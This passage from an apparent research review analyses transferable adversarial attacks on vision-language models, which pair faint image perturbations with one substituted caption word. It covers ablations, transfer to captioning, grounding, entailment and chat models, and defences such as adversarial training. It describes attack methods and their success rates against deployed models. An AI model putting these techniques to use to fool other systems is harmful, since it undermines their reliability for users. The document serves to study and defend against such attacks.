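Without the last stage, SGA and DRA should use the same altered captions, so any difference between them comes from their images. DRA's lead over SGA shrinks from 4.3 points to 0.9 on CLIP-ViT and from 2.3 to 0.4 on TCL, and it disappears on CLIP-CNN. DRA's more varied image sampling therefore seems to contribute very little at this pixel limit. SA-AET still leads SGA by six points on TCL, so its image attack appears to help there.

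### SimVLA's components

Ren and colleagues also undid SimVLA's three corrections one at a time. They ran every version with and without MIM-PGIA, the optimizer that searches for flat regions of the loss.

| Version | CLIP-ViT (%) | CLIP-CNN (%) | TCL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With MIM-PGIA** | | | |
| Full SimVLA | 52.52 | 56.69 | 63.65 |
| Word to replace chosen from the caption alone | 41.60 | 50.18 | 60.85 |
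| No word removed from the guiding captions | 51.49 | 57.18 | 63.54 |
| Second text attack restored | 45.77 | 51.78 | 62.65 |
| **Without MIM-PGIA** | | | |
| Full SimVLA | 50.67 | 55.09 | 59.43 |
| Word to replace chosen from the caption alone | 41.23 | 49.57 | 55.74 |
| No word removed from the guiding captions | 50.55 | 55.83 | 58.48 |
| Second text attack restored | 45.28 | 51.17 | 59.33 |

Using the image to decide which word to replace is the correction that helps most on every target. With MIM-PGIA, it adds 11 points on CLIP-ViT but only three on TCL. Leaving out the second text attack helps second most on the CLIP models, although in image retrieval on CLIP-ViT the two corrections add 3.6 points each. The overall pattern is the same across optimizers, but the size of the effects varies.

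Removing a word from the guiding captions never adds more than about one point, and CLIP-CNN's rates are slightly higher without this step. Ren and colleagues call the step necessary, but their results do not show that. Because only about 815 queries count on CLIP-ViT, a text-retrieval rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Comparisons on the same queries are more precise, but a one-point difference is still weak evidence.

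Another test compared ways of choosing the word to replace. Ren and colleagues used the caption's embedding, the image's embedding or the average of the two. On CLIP-ViT, the rates were 42.94%, 52.52% and 50.80%. On TCL, they were 61.85%, 63.65% and 64.23%. The image clearly provides useful information that the caption lacks, though on TCL it works just as well in combination with the caption. (The caption-only rates should match those in the ablation but are about one point higher on both targets, which is another reason not to read much into small differences.)

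Averaging the image embedding over resized, rotated or cropped copies instead of noisy ones gave attack success rates between 49.20% and 51.17% on CLIP-ViT, slightly below the 52.52% for noise. On CLIP-CNN, cropping did best. The kind of variation seems to matter much less than whether the attack uses the image at all.

Some of SimVLA's advantage over SGA remains unexplained. Without MIM-PGIA and with the word chosen from the caption alone, SimVLA still broke 55.74% of TCL's matches, compared with 46.68% for SGA without its second text attack. Both versions choose the word to replace in the same way and skip the second text attack. Removing a word from the guiding captions accounts for about one of the nine points between them. The rest must come from differences that the ablation did not cover, such as using noisy copies instead of resized ones.

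### A test that could settle the question

The direction of the guidance seems to matter more than the amount. The evidence favours using the clean image to choose the word and at least two captions to guide the image. It counts against letting the altered image decide the final word, at least when the target is CLIP. The only evidence for extra rounds is gains of two or three points on TCL, and none of these papers tested them on CLIP.

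Changing one step at a time cannot show whether one step helps only in the presence of another. A factorial test would run every combination of the main choices:

- **Word to replace:** chosen from the caption alone, or using the clean image.
- **Final substitute:** compared with the clean image, or with the altered one.
- **Captions guiding the image:** one or five.
- **Image copies:** five noisy copies at one size, or at five sizes.
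- **Image loss:** Co-Attack's or SGA's.

These five choices give 32 attacks. All of them should use the same candidate words, optimizer and number of gradient computations, so that no attack does better just because it uses more computation. Running each attack with each of the four models as the source would test it on both similar and dissimilar targets. Testing the altered images and captions separately would show which of the two each choice improves.

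Such a test is practical on a single RTX 3090, where SGA takes about 54 minutes to attack the Flickr30k test set with ALBEF as the surrogate. At that speed, running 32 attacks from each of four surrogates would take just under five days, and running everything with three random seeds would take about two weeks.

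## Transfer to captioning, grounding, entailment and chat models

Images altered to break retrieval also cause errors in other tasks, but the damage is small at the usual perturbation limit of 2/255. A captioning model describes the altered images slightly less well, and a model that locates objects makes a few more mistakes. Reported success rates are much higher in tests that also change a word in the text, but these results are harder to interpret because the new word can change the correct answer.

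| Test | Altered input | What counts as damage |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP retrieval, Ren and colleagues | image and caption | the correct match drops out of the top results |
| Captioning, Lu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues | image | the new caption is less like human captions |
| Grounding, Lu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues | image | the model finds fewer objects correctly |
| Grounding, Ren and colleagues | image and phrase | the model picks a different place |
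| Entailment, Ren and colleagues | image and sentence | the model's answer changes |
| Chat models, matching question, Ren and colleagues | image and caption | the model answers "mismatch" |
| Chat models, free description, Yu and colleagues | image | the description fits the picture less well |

### Retrieval with BLIP

Because BLIP also writes captions, retrieval and captioning can be compared on one target. For retrieval, Ren and colleagues used the usual limits of 2/255 and one replaced word. The table gives their text-retrieval rates on Flickr30k.

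| Attack | ALBEF → BLIP, R@1 (%) | ALBEF → BLIP, R@10 (%) | CLIP-CNN → BLIP, R@1 (%) | CLIP-CNN → BLIP, R@10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 36.07 | 12.20 | 13.62 | 2.03 |
| DRA | 37.18 | 14.02 | 15.21 | 2.44 |
| SA-AET | 43.31 | 16.97 | 14.23 | 2.34 |
| SimVLA | 57.18 | 27.34 | 25.52 | 6.00 |

With ALBEF as the surrogate, SimVLA's R@1 rate on BLIP falls between its rates on TCL (63.65%) and CLIP-ViT (52.52%). SimVLA leads SGA by 21 points on BLIP, a larger gap than on TCL.

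Ren and colleagues did not test the changed image and the changed word separately on BLIP. When CLIP-CNN is the surrogate, the changed word probably accounts for most of the effect. SGA's 13.62% on BLIP is close to the 14.33% it reached on TCL from the same surrogate, where BERT-Attack reached 11.70% without changing the image.

### Captioning

A captioning model receives no text from the attacker, so any damage must come from the altered image. Lu and colleagues made adversarial images on ALBEF using the retrieval objective, then had BLIP caption them. They scored BLIP's captions against the human captions in MSCOCO, mainly with the CIDEr metric.

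CIDEr scores a caption by how well its phrases of one to four words match those in human captions of the same image. Rarer phrases get more weight. If the human captions for 2,500 of 5,000 images contain a phrase, its weight is $\ln(5000/2500)=0.7$. If the captions for only 50 images contain it, the weight is $\ln(5000/50)=4.6$. Matching "surfboard" therefore counts for much more than matching "a man".

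For phrases of $n$ words, let $g_n(c)$ be the vector of weights for the model's caption $c$, and $g_n(r_j)$ the vector for the $j$-th of $m$ human captions. The score is the average cosine similarity:

$$\text{CIDEr}_n(c)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(g_n(c),\,g_n(r_j)\big)$$

CIDEr averages this over the four phrase lengths. Researchers rescale the result when they report it, so a score can exceed 100 and is not a percentage.

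The next table also includes SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations in two captions. The results at 8/255 come from Yu and colleagues. Their scores for clean images are identical to those of Lu and colleagues, which suggests that both groups used the same captioning model.

| Attack | Pixel limit | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 133.3 | 23.8 |
| Co-Attack | 2/255 | 125.5 | 22.8 |
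| SGA | 2/255 | 116.0 | 21.4 |
| SGA | 8/255 | 91.2 | 17.8 |
| DRA | 8/255 | 86.9 | 16.9 |
| SA-AET | 8/255 | 65.9 | 13.4 |
| GLEAM | 8/255 | 59.7 | 12.4 |
| DeBias-Attack | 8/255 | 56.3 | 11.9 |

At 2/255, SGA lowers BLIP's CIDEr by 17.3 points, or 13%, about twice as much as Co-Attack does. This average drop could mean that BLIP describes about one picture in eight completely wrongly and the rest as before, or that it describes many pictures a little less precisely. SPICE falls by 10%, so the attack changes the captions' content and not just their wording, but most of the content of the clean captions must have survived.

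The damage is much greater at 8/255. SGA lowers CIDEr by 32%, while DeBias-Attack lowers it by 58% and halves SPICE. This is good evidence that image changes computed for retrieval can transfer to a different model and task if the attacker is allowed a larger perturbation. The newer attacks also keep their advantage over SGA here, even though the text is unchanged.

### Grounding

In visual grounding, a model receives an image and a phrase such as "woman in red coat" and must mark the region the phrase describes. Accuracy is usually the share of phrases for which the model's box and the correct box have an overlap of at least 0.5, where overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two identical boxes have an overlap of exactly 0.5 when one is shifted sideways by a third of its width.

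Lu and colleagues tested SGA on RefCOCO+, a collection of such phrases, with ALBEF as both surrogate and target. The test therefore measures transfer from retrieval to grounding, but not to a different model. They altered only the images. Test A contains phrases about people, and test B contains phrases about other objects. The 8/255 rows are again from Yu and colleagues.

| Attack | Pixel limit | Validation accuracy (%) | Test A (%) | Test B (%) |
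|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.46 | 65.89 | 46.25 |
| Co-Attack | 2/255 | 54.26 | 61.80 | 43.81 |
| SGA | 2/255 | 53.55 | 61.19 | 43.71 |
| SGA | 8/255 | 50.45 | 57.71 | 41.34 |
| SA-AET | 8/255 | 46.03 | 53.13 | 37.12 |
| DeBias-Attack | 8/255 | 44.31 | 50.52 | 36.14 |

SGA lowers ALBEF's validation accuracy by about five points at 2/255 and eight at 8/255. It beats Co-Attack by less than one point on every part of the dataset. The drop is surprisingly small, given that ALBEF is the surrogate and SGA broke 97% of its matches in retrieval.

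The way ALBEF performs grounding probably explains much of the difference. A separate object detector proposes boxes, and ALBEF ranks them by which parts of the picture its multimodal encoder connects with the phrase. SGA changes the single vector that summarises the picture, which is enough to break a match with a whole caption, but the encoder may still connect a word such as "coat" with the right patches. ALBEF also chooses among only a few boxes in grounding, compared with 5,000 captions in retrieval.

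Ren and colleagues report much higher rates on the same dataset, but they altered both the image and the phrase, and they counted success differently. An attack succeeds in their test if the box for the altered pair overlaps the box for the clean pair by less than 0.5. With CLIP-ViT as the surrogate and ALBEF as the target, the rates were:

| Attack | Validation (%) | Test A (%) | Test B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
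| SGA | 54.92 | 50.00 | 61.08 |
| DRA | 55.12 | 49.56 | 61.01 |
| SA-AET | 55.04 | 49.63 | 61.61 |
| SimVLA | 56.93 | 52.83 | 61.61 |

More than half of the boxes moved, even though CLIP-ViT is a poor surrogate for attacks on ALBEF. In retrieval, SGA's image change alone, crafted on CLIP-ViT, broke only 3.86% of ALBEF's matches, so the altered phrase must account for most of these moves.

Many of the changes in the model's boxes may be correct. If a picture shows two men and the attack changes "man in blue shirt" to "man in red shirt", the model should mark the other man. RefCOCO+ phrases are short, so one new word can change most of what a phrase specifies. The measure compares the model's two boxes without checking them against the true location, so it cannot distinguish correct changes from mistakes.

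### Entailment

The same difficulty arises in visual entailment, the task of judging whether a picture supports a sentence. Ren and colleagues altered both the picture and the sentence in 2,000 pairs from the SNLI-VE dataset and counted an attack as successful if the relation changed.

| Attack | CLIP-ViT → ALBEF (%) | CLIP-ViT → TCL (%) | CLIP-CNN → ALBEF (%) | CLIP-CNN → TCL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
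| SGA | 32.97 | 33.32 | 32.72 | 33.42 |
| DRA | 32.70 | 33.77 | 32.52 | 33.72 |
| SA-AET | 33.17 | 34.02 | 32.37 | 33.67 |
| SimVLA | 38.97 | 38.67 | 39.07 | 38.12 |

SGA, DRA and SA-AET have nearly the same success rate in every column. With 2,000 pairs, a rate near 33% has a standard error of about one point, so the differences between these three mean little. Their image attacks differ a lot, which suggests that the image changes have little effect on the success rate. The choice of surrogate also has little effect.

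SimVLA's lead of about five points is too large to be noise. It probably comes from using the picture to choose which word to replace. But replacing a word that matters a lot to the match between a sentence and a picture is also likely to change the true relation between them. For a picture of two women on a bench, "two women are sitting" is true, but "two women are sleeping" may be false. If it is false, a model that switches from "supports" to "contradicts" has classified both sentences correctly.

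Such changes could account for much of a 33% success rate. On MNLI, a similar text-only task, people gave the expected label for only 70% of the examples BERT-Attack altered, although the attack could replace more than one word there.

### Asking chat models whether image and text match

Chat models answer in free text, so Ren and colleagues posed image-text matching as a question. They used ALBEF to generate adversarial image-caption pairs from Flickr30k, with the usual limits on changes to the image and the caption, and gave each pair to the chat model.

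The model is prompted to judge whether the text describes the image, allowing for small differences such as an extra colour. It should answer "mismatch" only if a main object or key attribute is clearly absent or contradicted. It starts its reply with "match" or "mismatch" and adds a brief explanation, which the scoring ignores. The success rate is the share of valid replies that contain the "mismatch" label.

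Ren and colleagues used 5,000 pairs per attack for most models but only the first 1,000 for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, because of the cost. They asked about each pair once.

| Chat model | SGA (%) | DRA (%) | SA-AET (%) | SimVLA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.70 | 50.34 | 52.28 | 68.80 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.60 | 51.12 | 51.38 | 70.58 |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | 91.08 | 90.14 | 90.20 | 94.12 |
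| GPT-4.1 nano | 69.01 | 61.48 | 62.03 | 72.76 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 68.57 | 61.58 | 61.44 | 72.43 |
| GPT-5 nano | 32.92 | 18.06 | 17.96 | 34.57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 47.44 | 22.86 | 22.66 | 49.53 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.70 | 32.20 | 31.50 | 56.40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.03 | 19.57 | 19.24 | 45.16 |

The test counts GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, as failing on 45% of pairs when the attack adds a faint pixel pattern and one new word. That figure can include correct answers, because the prompt tells the model to answer "mismatch" whenever the new word contradicts something important in the picture, and the test counts that answer as a successful attack.

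Ren and colleagues report no results for clean pairs, so readers cannot tell how often each model answers "mismatch" without an attack. LLaVA's rates are above 90% for all four attacks, so it may simply give that answer to most pairs. They also report no results for clean images with altered captions, which are needed to tell how much the altered image contributes. If a model answered "mismatch" for 5% of clean pairs, 43% of clean images with altered captions, and 45% of fully altered pairs, the reported success rate would be 45%, but altering the image would have added only two percentage points.

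The order of the attacks also suggests that the captions determine the result. DRA and SA-AET beat SGA in most retrieval tests but fall 7 to 25 points behind it on every chat model except LLaVA. The captioning results show that SA-AET has a more effective image attack than DRA, so it should lead DRA if the altered images have much influence on the answers. But the two methods, which choose the final word in much the same way, score within two points of each other on all nine models.

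It is less clear why the words chosen by DRA and SA-AET produce fewer "mismatch" answers than SGA's. SGA chooses its final word using only the altered image, SimVLA uses only the clean one, and DRA and SA-AET use both. This doesn't explain the order, because the two methods that use a single image have the highest rates. The average similarity between original and replacement words doesn't explain it either, since it is almost the same for SGA, DRA and SA-AET and slightly higher for SimVLA. Perhaps DRA and SA-AET happen to leave more captions roughly true, but people would have to read the captions to find out.

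Ren and colleagues take the lower rates on the first GPT-5 models to mean that these models are more robust than GPT-4.1. That may be right, but a model can also score low because it overlooks false words or applies the instruction to be flexible more generously. GPT-5 nano answered "mismatch" less often than the larger GPT-5 mini for every attack, either because it is harder to fool or because it notices fewer errors in the captions.

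Asking the same question about altered images paired with their original captions would give a much clearer result. The correct answer would still be "match", so any additional "mismatch" answers, compared with the clean pairs, would be errors caused by the changes to the pixels.

### Asking chat models to describe the picture

Yu and colleagues tested attacks without altered captions by asking five chat models to describe each adversarial picture within 50 words. They made the pictures on ALBEF with SA-AET and DeBias-Attack, using a default pixel limit of 8/255. They used CLIP to measure the cosine similarity between each picture and its description, and counted an attack as successful when the similarity fell below the mean for original inputs.

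| Chat model | Success, SA-AET (%) | Success, DeBias-Attack (%) | Mean similarity, SA-AET | Mean similarity, DeBias-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 3.70 | 10.50 | 0.3108 | 0.2973 |
| Qwen2-VL | 19.90 | 30.80 | 0.3151 | 0.3017 |
| Claude 3.5 | 52.71 | 67.71 | 0.3123 | 0.2981 |
| GPT-4o | 58.70 | 67.46 | 0.3390 | 0.3299 |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.36 | 62.37 | 0.3328 | 0.3264 |

The success rates for the last three models look high partly because about half of all clean descriptions should also fall below the clean mean. If the similarities are spread evenly around that mean, an attack with no effect would score around 50%. Compared with that baseline, SA-AET's 58.70% on GPT-4o is a gain of about nine points, and DeBias-Attack's 67.46% is a gain of about 17.

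The rates for BLIP-2 don't fit this definition. Only 3.70% of its descriptions fell below the threshold under SA-AET, which would normally mean that the attacked pictures got much better descriptions than the clean ones. BLIP-2 and Claude 3.5 also have nearly the same mean similarity under SA-AET, but their success rates are 49 points apart. The thresholds must have been very different, and Yu and colleagues don't list the clean means that would explain why.

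A second success rate, mASR, is meant to avoid dependence on one threshold. It averages the success rate over thresholds from 0.20 to 0.40. However, a description with similarity $s$ in this range counts as a success at every threshold above $s$, so the average is approximately

$$\text{mASR}\approx\frac{0.40-\bar s}{0.20}$$

where $\bar s$ is the mean similarity. For SA-AET on GPT-4o, this gives 30.5%, and the published figure is 31.18%. For DeBias-Attack on BLIP-2, it gives 51.4%, compared with 51.29%. The measure therefore restates the mean similarity on another scale and adds almost no new evidence.

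DeBias-Attack consistently lowers mean similarity slightly more than SA-AET does, by 0.006 to 0.014, or 2% to 5%. When pictures are compared one by one, excluding ties, DeBias-Attack has the lower similarity in 57% of cases on GPT-4o mini and 71% on BLIP-2, with the other three models in between. These shares count any difference, however small, so they don't measure how many descriptions were wrong. Yu and colleagues note that some descriptions of attacked pictures are still partly correct.

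A smaller test of SA-AET did include clean images. It used 100 Flickr30k images, a pixel limit of 16/255 and 100 attack steps, again with ALBEF as the surrogate. An attack counted as successful only if CLIP ranked at least one of 100 unrelated texts above the chat model's description, so making the description slightly vague would not be enough.

| Attack | GPT-4 (%) | Claude 3 (%) | Qwen-VL (%) |
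|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SGA | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| DRA | 16 | 22 | 15 |
| SA-AET | 18 | 24 | 16 |

No clean picture failed, so these failures can be attributed to the altered pixels. At eight times the usual limit on pixel changes, the best attack badly misled the chat models on about one picture in five. SA-AET's lead over DRA is only one or two pictures, but both did better than SGA on all three models. Their order was the reverse in the matching test with altered captions. Neither description test includes success rates for a GPT-5 model.

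## How joint attacks fare against defences

All the success rates so far are for unprotected models. To defend them, researchers have tried cleaning the inputs before they reach the model, training the image encoder on altered images, and training the whole model on altered images and captions together.

Cleaning the inputs barely helps. Adversarial training of the image encoder alone stops most attacks that change pixels but leaves the model as vulnerable to a changed word as before. Adversarial training on both pixel and word changes works best, although the Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA) still breaks nearly half of the image-text matches of the best-defended CLIP model.

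### Cleaning the inputs

Ren and colleagues tested two ways of cleaning the image against attacks made on ALBEF and aimed at CLIP-ViT. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values to fewer levels. The table gives R@1 rates for text retrieval on Flickr30k.

| Attack | No cleaning (%) | JPEG (%) | Reduced bit depth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 32.39 | 32.64 | 33.01 |
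| DRA | 36.69 | 34.60 | 34.97 |
| SA-AET | 37.81 | 37.06 | 35.71 |
| SimVLA | 52.52 | 49.69 | 50.67 |

Cleaning the images changes no attack's success rate by more than three points, and SGA does slightly better with it. Ren and colleagues conclude that these models rely on image and text matching in meaning, which makes low-level distortions less effective. A simpler explanation is that cleaning has little to remove, because SGA's image change alone breaks only about 11% of CLIP-ViT's matches. TCL would be a better target for this test because the pixel pattern matters much more there.

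Cleaning can also break matches by itself. Nearly all the rates in the table are consistent with a denominator of 815 queries, the number that CLIP-ViT matches correctly on unmodified inputs. If compression alone breaks one of those matches, that failure counts as a success for the attack, which could hide a small benefit from cleaning.

Ren and colleagues also tested two ways of cleaning the text, both of which assume the defender knows which word the attacker changed. Replacing that word with a random string lowered SGA's success rate from 32.39% to 30.31%, and deleting it lowered the rate to 27.85%. Their table labels both defences "Substitution", but they describe the second as deletion in the text. For DRA, the random string and JPEG compression each lowered the rate by 2.09 points, so replacing the word is not clearly better than cleaning the image.

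Surprisingly many matches still fail after the defender has removed every altered word. If deletion completely undid the word attack, only the altered image would remain, and SGA's rate should drop to about 11%.

This is probably because the caption loses an informative word either way. BERT-Attack targets the most influential word, so that is the word the defender deletes. Without "horse", the caption "a man rides a horse on the beach" fits a picture of a cyclist just as well.

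Pairing clean images with clean captions that lack the same words would test whether the deletion itself causes the remaining failures. If that alone broke 20% of the matches, most of those failures would come from the deletion. Deleting a random word from each caption would then show how much the choice of word matters. Ren and colleagues report neither test. A real defender would also have to find the altered word first, which is hard because the substitutes BERT generates fit the sentence.

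### Training the image encoder on altered images

Adversarial training uses PGD to alter the images at each training step, then trains the model on them. TeCoA and FARE apply this to CLIP's image encoder and leave its text encoder unchanged.

TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, uses images with class labels. It turns each label into a sentence $t_j$, such as "a photo of a dog", and trains the encoder to match the altered image with the right sentence. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, write this objective as

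$$\min_{f_I}\sum_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}-\log\frac{\exp\big(f_T(t_{y_i})\cdot f_I(x_i+\delta_i)\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(f_T(t_j)\cdot f_I(x_i+\delta_i)\big)}$$

where $y_i$ is the correct label of image $x_i$.

FARE needs no labels. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $f_I^0$, and trains the new encoder to give the altered image the embedding that the original gave the clean one:

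$$\min_{f_I}\sum_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|f_I^0(x_i)-f_I(x_i+\delta_i)\big\|_2^2$$

When Ren and colleagues transferred attacks from ALBEF to defended and undefended models, the defences seemed to make models more vulnerable. SGA's success rate was 58.00% on TeCoA and 41.60% on FARE, compared with 32.39% on ordinary CLIP-ViT.

However, these rates probably have different denominators. As in the 2022 Co-Attack results, the rates on the two robust models are multiples of 0.1% for text retrieval and 0.02% for image retrieval, which suggests that they include queries those models got wrong before any attack.

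The table gives the share of all image queries that fail after each attack. Ordinary CLIP-ViT gets 185 of the 1,000 queries wrong without an attack, so its figures add these to the matches each attack broke. This makes the three models comparable, assuming the 185 queries stay wrong under attack.

| Attack | Ordinary CLIP-ViT (%) | FARE (%) | TeCoA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 44.9 | 41.6 | 58.0 |
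| DRA | 48.4 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| SA-AET | 49.3 | 38.6 | 53.1 |
| SimVLA | 61.3 | 52.2 | 64.6 |

On this count, FARE does better than ordinary CLIP-ViT against all four attacks, by 3 to 11 points. TeCoA still does worse against all four. (The comparison assumes that the robust models have the same size of image encoder as CLIP-ViT.)

TeCoA's failures may come more from weak retrieval than from the attacks. If TeCoA ranks a correct caption first for fewer than 62% of clean images, SGA breaks a smaller share of TeCoA's originally correct matches than of CLIP-ViT's. Ren and colleagues give no clean results for either robust model, so this is a guess.

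*Robust CLIP* (2024), which introduced FARE, measured how far TeCoA and FARE training move the embeddings of clean ImageNet images from their original positions. With training at 2/255, the average loss was 236.9 for TeCoA and 32.7 for FARE. The text encoder stays fixed, so TeCoA's image embeddings may no longer lie close to the right captions. TeCoA also learns from short label sentences, which contain much less information than captions. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, similarly argue that matching images to fixed text embeddings in robust training for image classification reduces both clean accuracy and robustness.

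TeCoA and FARE can also hurt retrieval in BLIP. *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a clean text-retrieval score of 97.2% for the undefended model, 81.5% with TeCoA and 79.4% with FARE. The paper's own defence, which reduces the influence of function words such as "the", keeps the score at about 96.5% but gives less protection. In one test, an attacker with full access to the model changed only the image to try to bring a chosen wrong caption to the top. This succeeded 57.9% of the time without a defence, 9.7% with FARE and 22% to 25% with the paper's defence. The paper's retrieval tests leave the captions unaltered, so they do not show how its defence would handle a joint attack.

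### Training on both changes

Waseda, Tejero-de-Pablos and Echizen (2024), in *Multimodal Adversarial Defense for Vision-Language Models by Leveraging One-To-Many Relationships*, train on altered pairs instead. Their method, multimodal adversarial training (MAT), has the objective

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(v,t)}\;\max_{\delta_v,\,\delta_t}\;L(v+\delta_v,\,t+\delta_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights, $\delta_v$ and $\delta_t$ are the changes to the image and the caption, and $L$ is the model's ordinary training loss.

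Solving the inner problem exactly would take far too long, so MAT approximates it with the first two stages of SGA's pipeline, using only two PGD steps for the image. CLIP's contrastive loss then pulls the embeddings of the altered image and caption back together.

Waseda and colleagues trained CLIP-ViT on Flickr30k in several ways and attacked each version. The next table gives recall, the share of images for which the model still ranks a correct caption first. The TeCoA version they tested learns from captions instead of labels and updates both encoders, but it perturbs only the images during training. MAT+ is MAT with five human captions per image instead of one.

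| Training | Clean (%) | PGD, image only (%) | BERT-Attack, word only (%) | Co-Attack (%) | SGA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.1 | 11.9 | 75.4 | 11.0 | 0.6 |
| FARE | 75.9 | 69.7 | 53.2 | 41.8 | 27.1 |
| TeCoA with captions | 83.1 | 77.7 | 64.7 | 52.9 | 27.5 |
| MAT | 83.7 | 77.4 | 72.2 | 56.9 | 37.5 |
| MAT+ | 85.7 | 82.0 | 77.6 | 63.3 | 45.6 |

FARE loses only 8% of its clean recall to PGD but 30% to a single changed word. CLIP-ViT without fine-tuning loses about 28% to the same word attack, so FARE seems to offer no protection against it. MAT loses 14%, and MAT+ loses 9%.

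SGA lowers recall much more than Co-Attack does. MAT keeps a recall of 56.9% under Co-Attack but only 37.5% under SGA, and the TeCoA version drops from 52.9% to 27.5%. A defence tested only against PGD or Co-Attack may therefore look far stronger than it is.

These are almost certainly white-box results, because SGA cuts the undefended model's recall to 0.6%, and an attack transferred from ALBEF would probably lower it less. They measure how well MAT resists an attacker with full access, not which attacks transfer best to a defended model.

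MAT lowers clean recall to 83.7%, from 92.1% with ordinary fine-tuning. On MSCOCO, clean recall falls from 66.6% to 55.8%, and MAT's recall under SGA is only 17.7%. MAT also protects ALBEF and BLIP against SGA better than image-only training does. In captioning, where there is no text to attack, FARE did slightly better than MAT, with a CIDEr score of 77.8 compared with 74.4 for BLIP under attack.

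Waseda and colleagues' ablations partly mirror the findings about attacks, since cross-modal guidance also matters a lot in the defence. Recall under SGA fell from 37.5% to 16.2% when they moved the training images away from the images' own clean embeddings instead of from the altered captions. Adding a second text attack raised recall by only 0.6 points and made training 59% slower. Simple random edits to the caption gave a recall of 35.5%, almost as good as BERT-Attack, and took less than half the time per step.

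### Several captions for each image

MAT+ turns the idea behind SGA into a defence. SGA moves an image away from all its captions, and MAT+ trains the model to keep an altered image close to all of them. If trained with only one caption per image, the model may learn to resist changes that separate the image from that caption but remain vulnerable to other changes.

The additional captions raised CLIP's recall under SGA by about eight points on Flickr30k and its clean recall by two. Captions written by another model, InternVL, raised recall under SGA by three points. Adding images generated from the captions hardly helped, probably because the images looked too different from real photographs.

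Waseda and colleagues tested whether the gain came just from more training data. They prepared 60,000 extra images and 60,000 captions for 30,000 pairs from MSCOCO, and used them either as separate pairs or as further matches for the original images and captions.

| Training data | Clean (%) | SGA (%) | Share of clean recall kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 original pairs | 45.0 | 10.8 | 24 |
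| With extra material as separate pairs | 50.2 | 15.5 | 31 |
| With extra material as further matches | 54.6 | 16.3 | 30 |
| 90,000 original pairs | 53.9 | 16.1 | 30 |

Most of the gain under SGA comes from the extra material. Using that material as additional matches adds only 0.8 points under SGA, compared with 4.4 points on clean inputs. The one-to-many arrangement therefore seems to improve retrieval in general without helping the model keep a larger share of its matches under attack.

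### How to train the text encoder

MAT trains the model to match altered images with altered captions. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024) argue that this gives the model no useful guidance, because both the image and the caption are wrong. Their method, MMCoA, adds two contrastive losses with equal weight. One matches altered images with clean text, and the other matches clean images with altered text.

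The success of MAT counts against the strong form of that argument, but the published results don't allow a direct comparison. Zhou and colleagues trained MMCoA on ImageNet labels and tested its retrieval on MSCOCO under Co-Attack, but not under SGA. Recall for text retrieval was 13.22% for MMCoA, 10.94% for TeCoA and 3.94% for undefended CLIP. For image retrieval, MMCoA and TeCoA both scored 7.4%.

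In classification on ImageNet, MMCoA's accuracy under a joint attack was 30.02%, compared with 11.96% for TeCoA. Across 15 datasets, MMCoA's average lead was only two points. Zhou and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they tested protects much against changed words when the new data differ a lot from the training data.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues train the text encoder separately from the image encoder, with a method called LEAF. It uses FARE's objective, which trains the encoder to give an altered sentence the embedding that the original encoder gave the clean one. The text and image encoders therefore still work together. In retrieval with two changed characters, LEAF's recall was on average ten points higher than ordinary CLIP's.

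LEAF's training changes characters instead of words, and it excludes changes that create a new English word. Abad Rocamora and colleagues made these choices because word replacements often change a sentence's meaning. They cite an earlier attack whose creators found that 56.5% of its altered sentences meant something different. LEAF was not tested against word replacements or joint attacks, so its effectiveness against SGA is unknown.

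The same concern applies to MAT and MMCoA, which train the model to match a picture with a caption even when a substituted word has made the caption false. If "a man rides a bicycle" still has to match a picture of a man on a horse, the model may learn to ignore the difference between a bicycle and a horse. Ordinary retrieval tests would probably not reveal this, because few of their captions differ by a single word. A better test would check whether the defended model can still tell apart pictures whose true captions differ by only one word.
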